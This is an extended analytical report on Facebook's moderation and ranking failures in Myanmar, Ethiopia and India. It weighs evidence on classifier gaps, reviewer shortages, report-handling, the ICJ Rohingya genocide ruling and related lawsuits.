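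Accounts conflict on whether Facebook had hate speech classifiers for India. Facebook says it added one for Hindi in 2018 and one for Bengali in 2020. But in an undated document, employees complained of a "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers". A person familiar with the document told Culliford and Heath it was from 2021. The classifiers may have existed but caught little, or the employees may have meant the ones for violence and incitement, which Facebook added only in 2021.

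After Facebook made a country a priority, it typically took a year to build a hate speech classifier and improve enforcement, according to an internal note that Platformer quotes. The note suggested building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using faster tools where the violence was temporary. That is a sensible way to allocate engineers, but it requires guessing how long a conflict will last. If Facebook had started on an Amharic classifier at the time of the June 2020 audit, at that pace it would have finished about seven months into Ethiopia's civil war.

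### Where the 87% figure comes from

Critics of Facebook often say that 87% of its effort against misinformation went to the United States. The figure matches a count of working hours that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021. According to Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content. They spent 2.8 million of those hours, or 87.5%, on content posted in the United States, which left about 13% for the rest of the world.

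Sources describe the number differently. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) correctly gives it as staff hours spent on misinformation. *Meta's counter to hate speech*, by Alawadhi, reports Haugen's allegation as 13% of the total budget for countering both misinformation and hate speech. The Post found a similar split, 84% to 16%, in a 2020 summary of the misinformation budget, under the heading "global remit/language coverage". Neither the hours nor the Post's split covers hate speech review, so neither shows how much Facebook spent looking for incitement in Burmese.

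Bickert told Alawadhi that the 13% was "out of context", and that most of Facebook's resources against misinformation focused on content from outside the United States. As evidence, Bickert cited more than 80 fact-checking partners, most of which reviewed such content. The 13% figure and Bickert's claim could both be true if the count of hours left out the partners' work, but Bickert gave no alternative total.

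The United States had less than 10% of Facebook's daily users, so its content got at least 60 times as many hours per user as content from the rest of the world. Some of that gap may be because 2020 had a US presidential election.

### Reviewing fewer reports

In May 2019 Facebook announced internally that it would make hate speech harder to report. The note, titled "Maximizing the Value of Human Review", also said the company would automatically close reports if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. It explained that reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports and would do better to look for worse posts themselves. The note also cited cost, saying that the company was "clearly running ahead" of its budget for outside reviewers and would have to reduce capacity.

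Other documents from that year support this. Hindutva Watch's *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*, a repost of an Indian Express article, describes a plan to cut the cost of hate speech review by 15% by the end of June 2019. Review then cost more than $2 million a week, consistent with the $104 million a year in Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Newslaundry's *Facebook review team faced cost cuts amid rise in divisive content* (2021) describes suggestions in an August 2019 strategy note to review fewer user reports, fewer posts flagged by software and fewer appeals.

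Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, replied that the note did not advocate budget cuts for removing hate speech, that the company had made no such cuts, and that its teams had spent more hours on hate speech every year. This is hard to reconcile with the note, whose author wrote that "we need to cut a significant amount of our current capacity" to pay for new initiatives. But Facebook told the Journal that the savings went into better algorithms, so it may have moved money from reviewers to software without reducing the total.

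In English, that might have been a reasonable choice. If three reports in four are mistaken and a classifier can find worse posts, reviewers should probably spend more time on those posts. In a language with no classifier, reviewers have no such posts to turn to, and closing reports removes their main source of information. The rule about audience size, if Facebook applied it everywhere, would also have worked against small languages, because a call to attack a neighbouring village may have only 300 readers, all of whom live nearby.

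The 75% is an average too. Where the reporting form is badly translated, some reports will fail because the user picked the wrong category.

King and Gotimer wrote in August 2020 that Facebook's reviewers would be less likely to look at low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that the company was still closing some reports without human review.

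### Facebook's case for its priorities

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that dividing resources this way followed the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should address harms according to their scale, their severity and whether it can provide an effective remedy. Sissons and Isaac say Facebook applied them by ranking countries by risk, using more than 60 sources on topics such as past atrocities and civil rights. Staff also considered current events, such as elections, and how central Facebook was to life in each country.

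No company can build everything at once, and ranking countries by severity is better than having no ranking. Facebook had good reason to put Ethiopia at the top, but the ranking does little to justify leaving the country without a hate speech classifier.

Sissons also pointed out that the United Nations has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers moderating in more than 70. The comparison makes Facebook's coverage look better than it was, because the United Nations doesn't run a social network in languages such as Amharic. The Post counted more than 90 languages with over 10 million speakers each, and Facebook offered its menus in more than 110. Haugen told the UK Parliament that even the languages Facebook claimed to support mostly got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets".

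Sissons said that training a hate speech classifier is expensive and takes many months, which is plausible given the hundred thousand labelled posts. Money was probably a smaller obstacle than time and qualified people. Hate speech review in 2019 cost less than 0.4% of Facebook's 2020 profit of $29 billion, and the company says it had spent $13 billion on safety since 2016. Evelyn Douek, a researcher on the regulation of online speech, agreed that the work takes time but told Iyengar that companies tend to start it after they enter a market, "once the problems crop up".

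By October 2021 Facebook was running hate speech detection in Amharic, Oromo and Burmese, and had hired reviewers in 12 new languages that year. In Ethiopia, these improvements came after the war had begun.

### Risk, market value or political attention

The documents suggest that Facebook prioritized the United States and that, elsewhere, public attention influenced where resources went more than the risk of violence did. In early 2021 Facebook did choose more than a dozen languages, including Amharic and Oromo, for new automated systems based partly on "risk of offline violence". But if risk had been decisive, those two languages would have been a high priority before the war.

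Market value explains India's place in the top election tier, since India had more Facebook users than any other country. It explains Iran's place there less well, because Iran's government blocks Facebook. It also doesn't explain why France and Italy, both rich countries, shared the 16% reported by the Post with India and the rest of the world. If advertising revenue had determined the split, Western Europe should have received more.

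Myanmar is the best evidence that Facebook's moderation effort depended on outside attention. The mass violence against the Rohingya peaked in 2017, but two former employees told the Post that Facebook began flooding the country with resources in 2018, after a United Nations report linked the company to the violence. Facebook may have learned from the report how serious the danger was, but then it would probably have used the same tools in other dangerous places, and it used many of them only in Myanmar. One of the former employees asked, "Why just Myanmar?" and said there was less incentive to work on countries with a lower profile.

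Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, reported the same pattern in how the company handled networks of fake accounts that supported politicians. According to The Verge, Facebook moved quickly against such networks in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but put off or ignored reports from Afghanistan, Iraq and much of Latin America. Zhang said that Facebook did not act against harm unless it saw "enough of a PR risk".

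Political attention could also weaken enforcement, a problem that more reviewers and better classifiers would not have solved. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook note, reported that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. In India, employees held back from nominating a Hindu nationalist organisation for designation as dangerous because of "political sensitivities".

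## Myanmar: incitement in a language almost nobody at Facebook could read

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority in the west of Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country. They had faced discrimination and violence for decades before Facebook arrived in 2011. By 2017, when the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh, Facebook was the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and the company could read very little of what they posted.

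### Phones, Facebook and the Mandalay riots

Two Rohingya women who are suing Facebook's owner, Meta, allege that the company gave tens of millions of people in Myanmar access to Facebook by arranging with telecommunications firms to install it on phones before they went on sale. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, recounts their allegations, but no court has tested them. Facebook became so dominant that, in a phrase Amnesty International quotes, "Facebook is the Internet", and users who doubted a rumour they saw there would often have had to check it on Facebook too.

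In July 2014 a post that falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl spread through the city of Mandalay. Buddhist and Muslim groups fought, people died, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook because they thought it was helping to incite the violence. The block does not show how many of the rioters had seen the post on Facebook.

### Warnings, and a sticker pack that backfired

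Facebook had other warnings before the riots. Amnesty International documents that local activists contacted the company between 2012 and 2017 and made several trips to its headquarters in California. They told Facebook explicitly that it risked contributing to a genocide. The company's own research on extremism, which was not specifically about Myanmar, concluded in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem".

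Facebook supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", and released a pack of stickers that users could post under hateful content to promote peace. According to an activist who worked on the campaign, the ranking software counted each sticker as another sign that people were enjoying the post, so the stickers made hateful posts more visible.

This is one person's account, and no published internal document confirms it. But it fits the way the ranking later rewarded hostile and critical comments alike. The events also took place years before Facebook adopted MSI in 2018, so the fault can't have started with that formula. A Burmese-speaking reviewer could have deleted a hateful post, but the campaign's supporters could only respond to it, and the software counted their responses as engagement.

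### How many people could read Burmese

In mid-2014 Facebook staff admitted that the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator devoted to Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. Published counts put the number at four in 2015 and five in April 2018, when Facebook had about 18 million users in the country. In November 2018 Alex Warofka, a product policy manager at Facebook, announced in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that the company had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages to review content and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year.

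These counts can all be right, because they come from different dates and most of the hiring took place during 2018. They may also cover different people. Facebook paid outside firms for much of its reviewing, so a count of its own employees could be lower than the number of people reading Burmese posts.

None of the counts is from the months of the attacks. Amnesty International says Meta has never disclosed how many Burmese-speaking moderators it had in 2017. If the number was close to the five reported the following April, each was responsible for about 3.6 million users. With 99 reviewers, each would have been responsible for about 180,000.

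Users' reports did little to make up for the shortage. Many Rohingya reported posts that attacked them, but the company repeatedly failed to enforce its own rules. A United Nations fact-finding mission had the same experience with a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission. More than 1,000 people shared the post, and some comments called for the person's death. The mission reported it several times and described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective".

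The women suing Meta allege that people could post in Burmese but that the form for reporting posts was only in English. If so, Facebook was relying on reports from people who may not have been able to read the form.

It had to rely on them because its software found so little. Warofka gives the share of hate speech that Facebook identified before a user reported it, out of all the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar:

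| Period | Share Facebook found itself |
|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 13% |
| April to June 2018 | 52% |
| July to September 2018 | 63% |

So at the end of 2017, users had to find about seven in every eight of the posts that Facebook acted on. The share that Facebook found itself rose quickly in 2018, and by the autumn it was higher in Myanmar than the 52% Zuckerberg gave that November for hate speech on Facebook as a whole. This supports the former employees who said the company flooded Myanmar with resources after the United Nations criticised it. But like Zuckerberg's figures, the percentages leave out everything Facebook missed, and they would also rise if users gave up reporting posts.

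Some of the difficulty was technical. Most software stores text using Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each character. Myanmar mostly used another system, Zawgyi, in which the same numbers can stand for different characters. A program trained on text in one system may therefore fail to recognise the same insult in the other. Warofka wrote that this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report. Facebook responded by dropping Zawgyi as an interface option for new users and working on font converters.

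Encoding is a fair excuse for slow progress on classifiers, but not for having so few reviewers, since people in Myanmar could read both encodings. In 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected posts for *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation*. The posts called the Rohingya or other Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists, and urged people to shoot or exterminate them. Facebook's rules specifically prohibited this, so a lack of rules wasn't the problem either. Almost all the posts were in Burmese, and some had been up for as long as six years.

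### The army's secret network

On 25 August 2017 an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police and army posts. Myanmar's forces responded with what they called "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State, killing and raping people and burning villages. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to a later judgment by the International Court of Justice, gives the court's figures of at least 10,000 people killed, about 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed, and more than 700,000 people driven into Bangladesh. By Amnesty International's count, those driven out were more than 80% of the Rohingya living in northern Rakhine.

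On 1 September the army's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook under his own name that "absolutely, our country has no Rohingya race". Facebook banned him in 2018, and he seized power in a coup in 2021.

The army also posted in secret. In 2024 the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions, published *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, a study of 43 pages that Facebook had removed in August 2018. According to the study's summary, the company removed six for human rights violations and 37 for misrepresenting who ran them. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reported that investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on the pages from July to December 2017, or about 57 a day. Most of the pages showed no link to the army, and some appeared to be about celebrities and popular culture.

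Investigators connected the pages because many shared creators, administrators or editors, and the same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the pages also regularly used the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, as the Myanmar military. The study covered both the 55 days before the attacks of 25 August and the army's operations, and the campaign was still running while villages were being burned.

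This is strong evidence of who was behind the posts, because it comes from technical records as well as from what the posts said, but it is much weaker evidence of how they spread. A page that poses as a fan page collects followers, who might see its posts even in a chronological feed. The network could have reached a large audience without help from the ranking, although the ranking may well have added to it. The IIMM also looked only at pages Facebook had already caught, so its count does not show how much of the hate speech in Myanmar came from the army and how much from ordinary users.

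### Facebook's admission

In 2018 Facebook paid Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit organisation, to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people in Myanmar, as well as Facebook employees, between May and September.

Warofka wrote that Facebook agreed with BSR's conclusion that, before 2018, "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". The admission covers the company's neglect and hostile users' abuse of the platform, but not the ranking objective. BSR's recommendations, as Warofka lists them, concern governance, enforcement of the rules, engagement with local groups, advocacy for better laws, and preparation for future risks such as the 2020 election. BSR also said that Facebook alone could not bring about the changes Myanmar needed.

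Some of the measures Facebook announced affected the ranking. It would show graphic posts and dehumanising comments to fewer people while reviewers looked at them, and it planned to reduce the reach of posts from people and pages in Myanmar that published spam or sensational material. So the company was prepared to use the feed to limit harm, even though it didn't say in its admission that the feed had contributed to that harm.

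### Evidence on ranking and evidence on content

The UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role in the atrocities, and it called for the investigation and prosecution of senior military officers. Its evidence on Facebook mainly concerned what people posted and how the company responded. The mission did not claim to have measured the effect of those posts, and recommended that someone "independently and thoroughly" examine how far the posts had led to violence. BSR's interviews could show what people in Myanmar had experienced on Facebook, but not how many more people saw a post because of its score.

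Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta had substantially contributed to the harm and owed the survivors a remedy. It also criticised Facebook for concentrating its improvements since 2018 on moderation, an approach it argued treats the company as a neutral judge of other people's posts. Of the four investigations, its own had the most evidence about ranking, because it could use the documents Haugen had disclosed.

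Those documents mostly describe Facebook as a whole. In one from December 2019, for example, an employee wrote that the company could at least stop "magnifying harmful content by giving it unnatural distribution". The documents contain no estimate of how much further an anti-Rohingya post travelled in Myanmar than it would have in a chronological feed. The sticker story is about Myanmar, but it is an anecdote.

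I think Amnesty International is probably right that the ranking amplified some of these posts. Facebook's usual formula in 2017 counted an angry reaction as five likes, so a post that made thousands of people furious with the Rohingya would have done well under it. There is still a lot of doubt about how much of Meta's contribution came from the ranking, although Amnesty wrote that its analysis "leaves little room for doubt" about the contribution itself. When Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from spreading hatred of the Rohingya, the company said it could not answer because of ongoing lawsuits.

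### The genocide judgment of November 2026

The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. This was the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). Myanmar denies genocide and says its forces were fighting terrorism. Its government called the ruling a "great disappointment", AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

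*The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, explains that the IIMM had given its Facebook study to both sides and that The Gambia used it to argue that the army deliberately produced and spread hate speech. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has eight paragraphs on the "Facebook military network". In a Mastodon post, Staschen (2026) quoted the court's finding that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network. The court also considered anti-Rohingya hate speech as one of the factors that might reveal intent to commit genocide.

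However, the court held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Direct and public incitement is a specific offence under the convention, so a state can spread hatred of a group on a large scale without committing it. Because the case was about Myanmar's conduct, the court did not have to decide whether Facebook was at fault. Its findings on the network cover who spread the material, but not how Facebook's ranking affected its reach.

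### Testing Facebook's moderation in 2026

The best evidence on whether Facebook has since repaired its moderation in Myanmar comes from a local group, Human Rights Myanmar. For its report *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), researchers searched Facebook, Telegram and TikTok from August 2025 to July 2026 for posts serious enough that international law would allow or require a state to restrict them. They judged this using the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN test that considers the local context, the speaker's influence and intent, the post's content and reach, and how likely it is to lead to harm. They found 612 such posts, 232 of them on Facebook. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya.

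The test covered only Facebook. Researchers watched each post for a month before reporting those still up, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report. They sent the reports from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible connection to the group.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still public |
|---|---|---|
| After one month, before any report from the group | 132 | 100 (43%) |
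| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 (36%) |

Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never ruled on eight. The median wait was four days for a report and another six and a half days for an appeal. Most people who see a post see it soon after it goes up, so even a successful appeal would have come too late to make much difference.

Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The reports it accepted showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that the system may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline, without anyone assessing them, but the group also lists innocent explanations, such as handling reports in batches. In 2019 Facebook planned to close low-priority reports automatically, but nobody outside the company can check whether something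 similar explains the pattern in 2026.

The 57% figure for posts that disappeared in the first month may overstate or understate the share Facebook removed. Some users may have deleted their own posts, since Facebook shows the same notice whatever the reason for a post's disappearance. But the group could find only posts that were public when it searched, so the sample leaves out anything Facebook removed immediately. The low success rate for reports may understate how well reporting worked, because the group reported only posts that had already survived a month. Reports from other users may have led to some of the 132 early deletions.

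The sample is also weak evidence about the most dangerous posts, because researchers reported those at once and left them out of the data. Watching them for a month could have put people at risk. Only about 1% of the remaining Facebook posts called for or justified imminent physical harm. Three-quarters contained slurs or mockery, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or terrorists. A classifier that looks for explicit threats would miss most of these posts. Some of Facebook's rejections may also reflect a disagreement about which posts to prohibit rather than an inability to read Burmese.

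In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Facebook removed 12.2 million pieces of content worldwide for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share of this content that it found before users reported it fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Human Rights Myanmar can't show that the policy change caused the results it found. But the change made Facebook depend more on user reports, and the group's reports in Myanmar almost never worked.

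The group also planned to measure amplification, but gave up after months of monitoring because the platforms did not give outside researchers enough data for reliable numbers. It did notice that new accounts soon began to receive recommendations for discriminatory posts after researchers used them to search for material about groups such as ethnic or religious minorities. That suggests Facebook's recommendations still lead some people to such posts, but it doesn't show how often, or how much further the posts spread as a result.

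Facebook no longer publishes the kind of country figures that Warofka gave in 2018, so it is hard to say whether its moderation in Myanmar has improved since. It is almost certainly better than in 2014, when one person in Dublin was reading the reports. The hatred has also spread to other Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live, and Ashley Kinseth describes a surge of hate speech there in *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, 2026).

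### The Rohingya lawsuits

Rohingya plaintiffs filed parallel lawsuits against Meta in the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2021. Separately, refugee groups in Bangladesh asked the company to fund a $1 million education project in their camps.

The American case is a proposed class action that seeks at least $150 billion. The two plaintiffs argue that Facebook was a defective product. They allege that it rewarded people with likes and comments for writing hateful posts, that it amplified those posts, and that it did not let users report them in Burmese. A lower court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline to sue.

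On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. The court held that recommending posts to users is part of publishing them, so the law protects Meta from claims about its algorithm. It also rejected the claim about Burmese reporting, partly because the plaintiffs had barely argued it. They may have been mistaken not to argue it more fully, since the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter over its reporting system in 2025.

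The judges noted that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others, which counted in Meta's favour legally. But an engagement objective can reward hatred of the Rohingya without singling them out.

All three judges were unhappy with the precedents they had to follow. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, wrote that recommending content goes beyond what publishers traditionally do and that the full court should reconsider the question. Judge Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, said the court had read too much into Section 230. Eric Goldman, a law professor, disagrees with all three. He argues in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that choosing what to promote is central to publishing.

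The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta had opposed the request by 4 June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*), and no decision had been reported by early December. Goldman points out that the appeals court never reviewed the ruling that the plaintiffs had sued too late, so the case could fail on that ground even if the full court reheard it and narrowed Section 230. Unless the plaintiffs overcome both obstacles, they will not be able to prove their allegations at trial or use the case to obtain Facebook's records of how its software ranked posts in Burmese.

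## Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and India: the same failure after the warnings

Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had done too little in Myanmar. By then, mobs in Sri Lanka had attacked Muslims after rumours spread on the platform. Ethiopia's civil war began two years later, so the company had time to apply what it had learned, and ignorance explains little of what followed.

A better explanation is that most of what Facebook had built for Myanmar worked only there. Burmese-speaking reviewers couldn't read Amharic, and a converter for Burmese fonts didn't help in Ethiopia. Changes to the ranking would have worked in other languages, but the company kept the strongest of them for emergencies. Each new country therefore started with few reviewers and few tools, and the ranking there kept its usual objective.

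### Warnings before Ethiopia's war

Facebook mattered more in Ethiopia than its number of users suggests. Fewer than one in ten Ethiopians use it, according to *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026). But experts told the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, that Ethiopian media barely covered the areas affected by conflict and that people used Facebook to share news about the conflict.

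Facebook had several warnings. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to stay in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society groups and give them channels for quickly reporting dangerous posts (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The internal audit followed in June 2020, when the company still had no hate speech classifiers for Amharic or Oromo.

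On 29 June 2020 a gunman in Addis Ababa killed Hachalu Hundessa, a singer who campaigned for better treatment of the Oromo, Ethiopia's largest ethnic group. At least 150 people died in the riots that followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* says hate speech and incitement that spread rapidly on Facebook made the riots worse. But the government cut off the internet the next morning, so few people inside the country could have seen new posts during most of the unrest. Posts could still have done damage on the first night, and people abroad kept writing them.

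The riots are clearer evidence of how unprepared Facebook was. It translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only afterward. Until then, an Ethiopian who read only those languages could not have checked whether a threat broke the rules.

Accounts differ on when Facebook recognised the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations says the company designated Ethiopia an at-risk country only in 2021, after the war had begun, but the internal documents that the Washington Post described place Ethiopia in the highest risk group already in 2020. The Council may have confused the two rankings, since it also treats the war rooms for elections in the United States, India and Brazil as part of the at-risk system. If the documents are right, Facebook identified the risk before the war and still lacked the tools when it began, which reflects worse on the company than a late designation would.

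### Moderation during the Tigray war

In November 2020 a two-year war began between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray. Militias from the neighbouring Amhara region fought on the government's side, and many Facebook posts treated Tigrayan civilians as part of the enemy.

In March 2021, an internal Facebook team warned that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities, according to Mackintosh's report for CNN. The team had found a network of accounts linked to Fano, an Amhara militia, that called for violence, recruited fighters and raised money. It recommended removing the accounts but wrote that the company's existing measures were not enough.

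That October, Dejene Assefa, an activist with more than 120,000 followers, posted on Facebook that the war was with "those you grew up with, your neighbor". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, users shared the post more than 900 times before Facebook took it down, and copies stayed up.

Martha Dark of Foxglove, a legal campaign group supporting a lawsuit against Meta, told Goldberg that in November 2021 Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who covered three of the country's 86 languages. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the number of users there at seven million. If both figures are right, each moderator was responsible for about 280,000 users, compared with about 180,000 for each reviewer in Myanmar at the end of 2018. Two outside organisations, AFP and PesaCheck, had five fact-checkers between them.

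In its defence, Meta says it employs staff with local knowledge and keeps improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, the country's four most widely spoken languages. Dark counted only three languages, so Meta may have added one later or counted differently. Covering the biggest languages first is sensible, but the list doesn't show how many moderators read each one. Twenty-five moderators split evenly among three languages would be about eight for each, before allowing for nights, weekends and holidays.

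Facebook also experimented with a system for finding harmful posts without reading them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it looked for patterns resembling those around material the company had already identified as harmful. Employees wanted to use it in places like Ethiopia because it needed little knowledge of the language. Such a system could find a coordinated network, but it is less likely to detect a new rumour that an ordinary user posts in good faith.

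### A post the classifier scored as low risk

In late July 2021 an Ethiopian man posted such a rumour in Amharic. He wrote that Tigrayan civilians in the town of Raya Kobo were leading TPLF fighters door to door so the fighters could rape women and loot homes. The Oversight Board's December 2021 decision, *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, describes in unusual detail how Facebook handled the post.

An Amharic classifier flagged the post, so the Council on Foreign Relations is wrong that Facebook still had no hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia in late 2021, although it may be right about misinformation classifiers. But the classifier gave the post a low score, well below the threshold for automatic removal. The post reached a human reviewer because Meta regularly sampled Amharic posts with high and low scores to improve the classifier. Without that sampling, the post might have stayed up until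 a user reported it. It drew nearly 5,000 views in about a day, and one commenter wrote that the only option was "to stand together for revenge".

Two Amharic-speaking moderators judged in turn that the post was hate speech. When the Board chose to review the case, Meta decided both had been wrong and restored the post. The Board then ordered Meta to remove it again under a different rule, which bans unverifiable rumours that contribute to a risk of imminent violence.

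Meta complied but rejected the Board's reasoning. Culliford (2022) reported Meta's objection that the Board's approach would impose "a journalistic publishing standard on people". The objection has some merit. The post's author said he was trying to protect his community, and the Board itself accepted that true reports of atrocities can save lives. In a region with almost no reporters, a ban on unverified claims could silence witnesses as well as people spreading rumours.

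The case also suggests that more language coverage alone might not have fixed the problem. By this time Facebook had a classifier, Amharic-speaking reviewers and a regional team that supplied context. The reviewers took the post down within a day, but the company overruled them. Meta told the Board that nothing suggested the claims were false or unverifiable, because no fact-checker had examined them. The country had only five fact-checkers, so the lack of a fact-check was very weak evidence that a claim was true.

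Facebook had by then designated Ethiopia a top-level crisis, and a team met every week to discuss it. The company set up a special operations centre for the June 2021 election and another in September, but closed each within the month it opened. The war lasted another year after the second centre closed.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta commission an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and dangerous rumours in Ethiopia, including whether Meta's language capabilities were adequate. It wanted the assessment finished within six months and published in full. In January 2022 Meta promised to "assess the feasibility" of this. The Board noted in a later decision that Meta had described the recommendation as work it already did, but had published nothing to demonstrate it. Meta had paid for an outside assessment of Myanmar and published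 it.

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness ran a smaller test with Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, submitting 12 advertisements that contained extreme hate speech in Amharic. Facebook approved all 12. Global Witness told the company and about a week later submitted two more, which Facebook also approved. The researchers withdrew the advertisements before anyone saw them. Global Witness notes in *Africa: Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy* that the lawsuit against Meta draws on this research. Fourteen advertisements are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Facebook may check advertisements differently from ordinary posts. Still, the Amharic classifier was already in use a year before the test, and Facebook approved the last two advertisements after a direct warning.

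### Amnesty International's findings

Amnesty International investigated the war and concluded in *A death sentence for my father* (2023) that Meta had contributed to serious human rights abuses against Tigrayans through both its ranking and its moderation. It also found that many of the failures from Myanmar had recurred, although Meta said it had learned from them.

The finding on moderation is the better supported of the two. Facebook had recruited local organisations as "trusted partners" to alert it to dangerous posts, and a member of the programme told Amnesty that the company was "extremely slow" to respond and didn't understand the context. Gathimba cites a partner in Ethiopia who recalled Facebook staff saying they were not "arbiters of truth". The partners had the language skills and local knowledge that Facebook lacked, but only Facebook could remove posts.

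The finding on ranking has the same weakness as the one on Myanmar, because Meta has not published figures showing how much further its ranking spread posts against Tigrayans. Amnesty is also not neutral, since it has joined the Kenyan lawsuit against Meta as an interested party and one of the people suing used to work for Amnesty.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

Amnesty took its title from the case of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan, linked him to the TPLF, and gave his workplace and home address. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and they urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

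His son, Abrham Meareg, makes further allegations that no court has yet tested. He told Goldberg that the accusations against his father were false, and that he reported the posts repeatedly through Facebook's system but the company ignored him. Eight days after the killing, he says, Facebook replied that the posts violated its rules. If so, the rules were adequate and a reviewer able to apply them looked at the posts, but only about four weeks after the first one appeared.

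Abrham also says that the killers quoted what they had seen on Facebook to justify themselves. If he is right, particular posts can be connected to a particular killing, which is much more direct evidence than exists for most of the violence in Myanmar. The men might still have found Meareg without the posts, since he worked at a large public university.

Foxglove goes further in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* and says that Facebook promoted the posts through its "profit-maximising algorithm". No published evidence shows how Facebook ranked them, though the claim is plausible because hostile comments would have raised their score. But a post with someone's home address can be deadly even if only a few dozen people nearby see it, so slow removal may have mattered more than the ranking.

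### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher who says Facebook posts falsely accused him of being a TPLF agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They chose Kenya because the contractor that reviewed posts for much of Africa worked in Nairobi.

They want an apology, more moderators and a restitution fund for victims. allAfrica's *Kenya: Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling* puts the fund at $2.4 billion, while Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* puts it at 1.6 billion. According to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case*, they also want Facebook to demote incitement, starting with the emergency steps it took after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta can hardly argue that such steps are impossible, because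 Facebook has already taken them.

The High Court of Kenya's ruling in *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* records the petition's claims that Facebook's algorithm recommends incitement to users in Kenya and that the company discriminates against African users by treating people elsewhere better.

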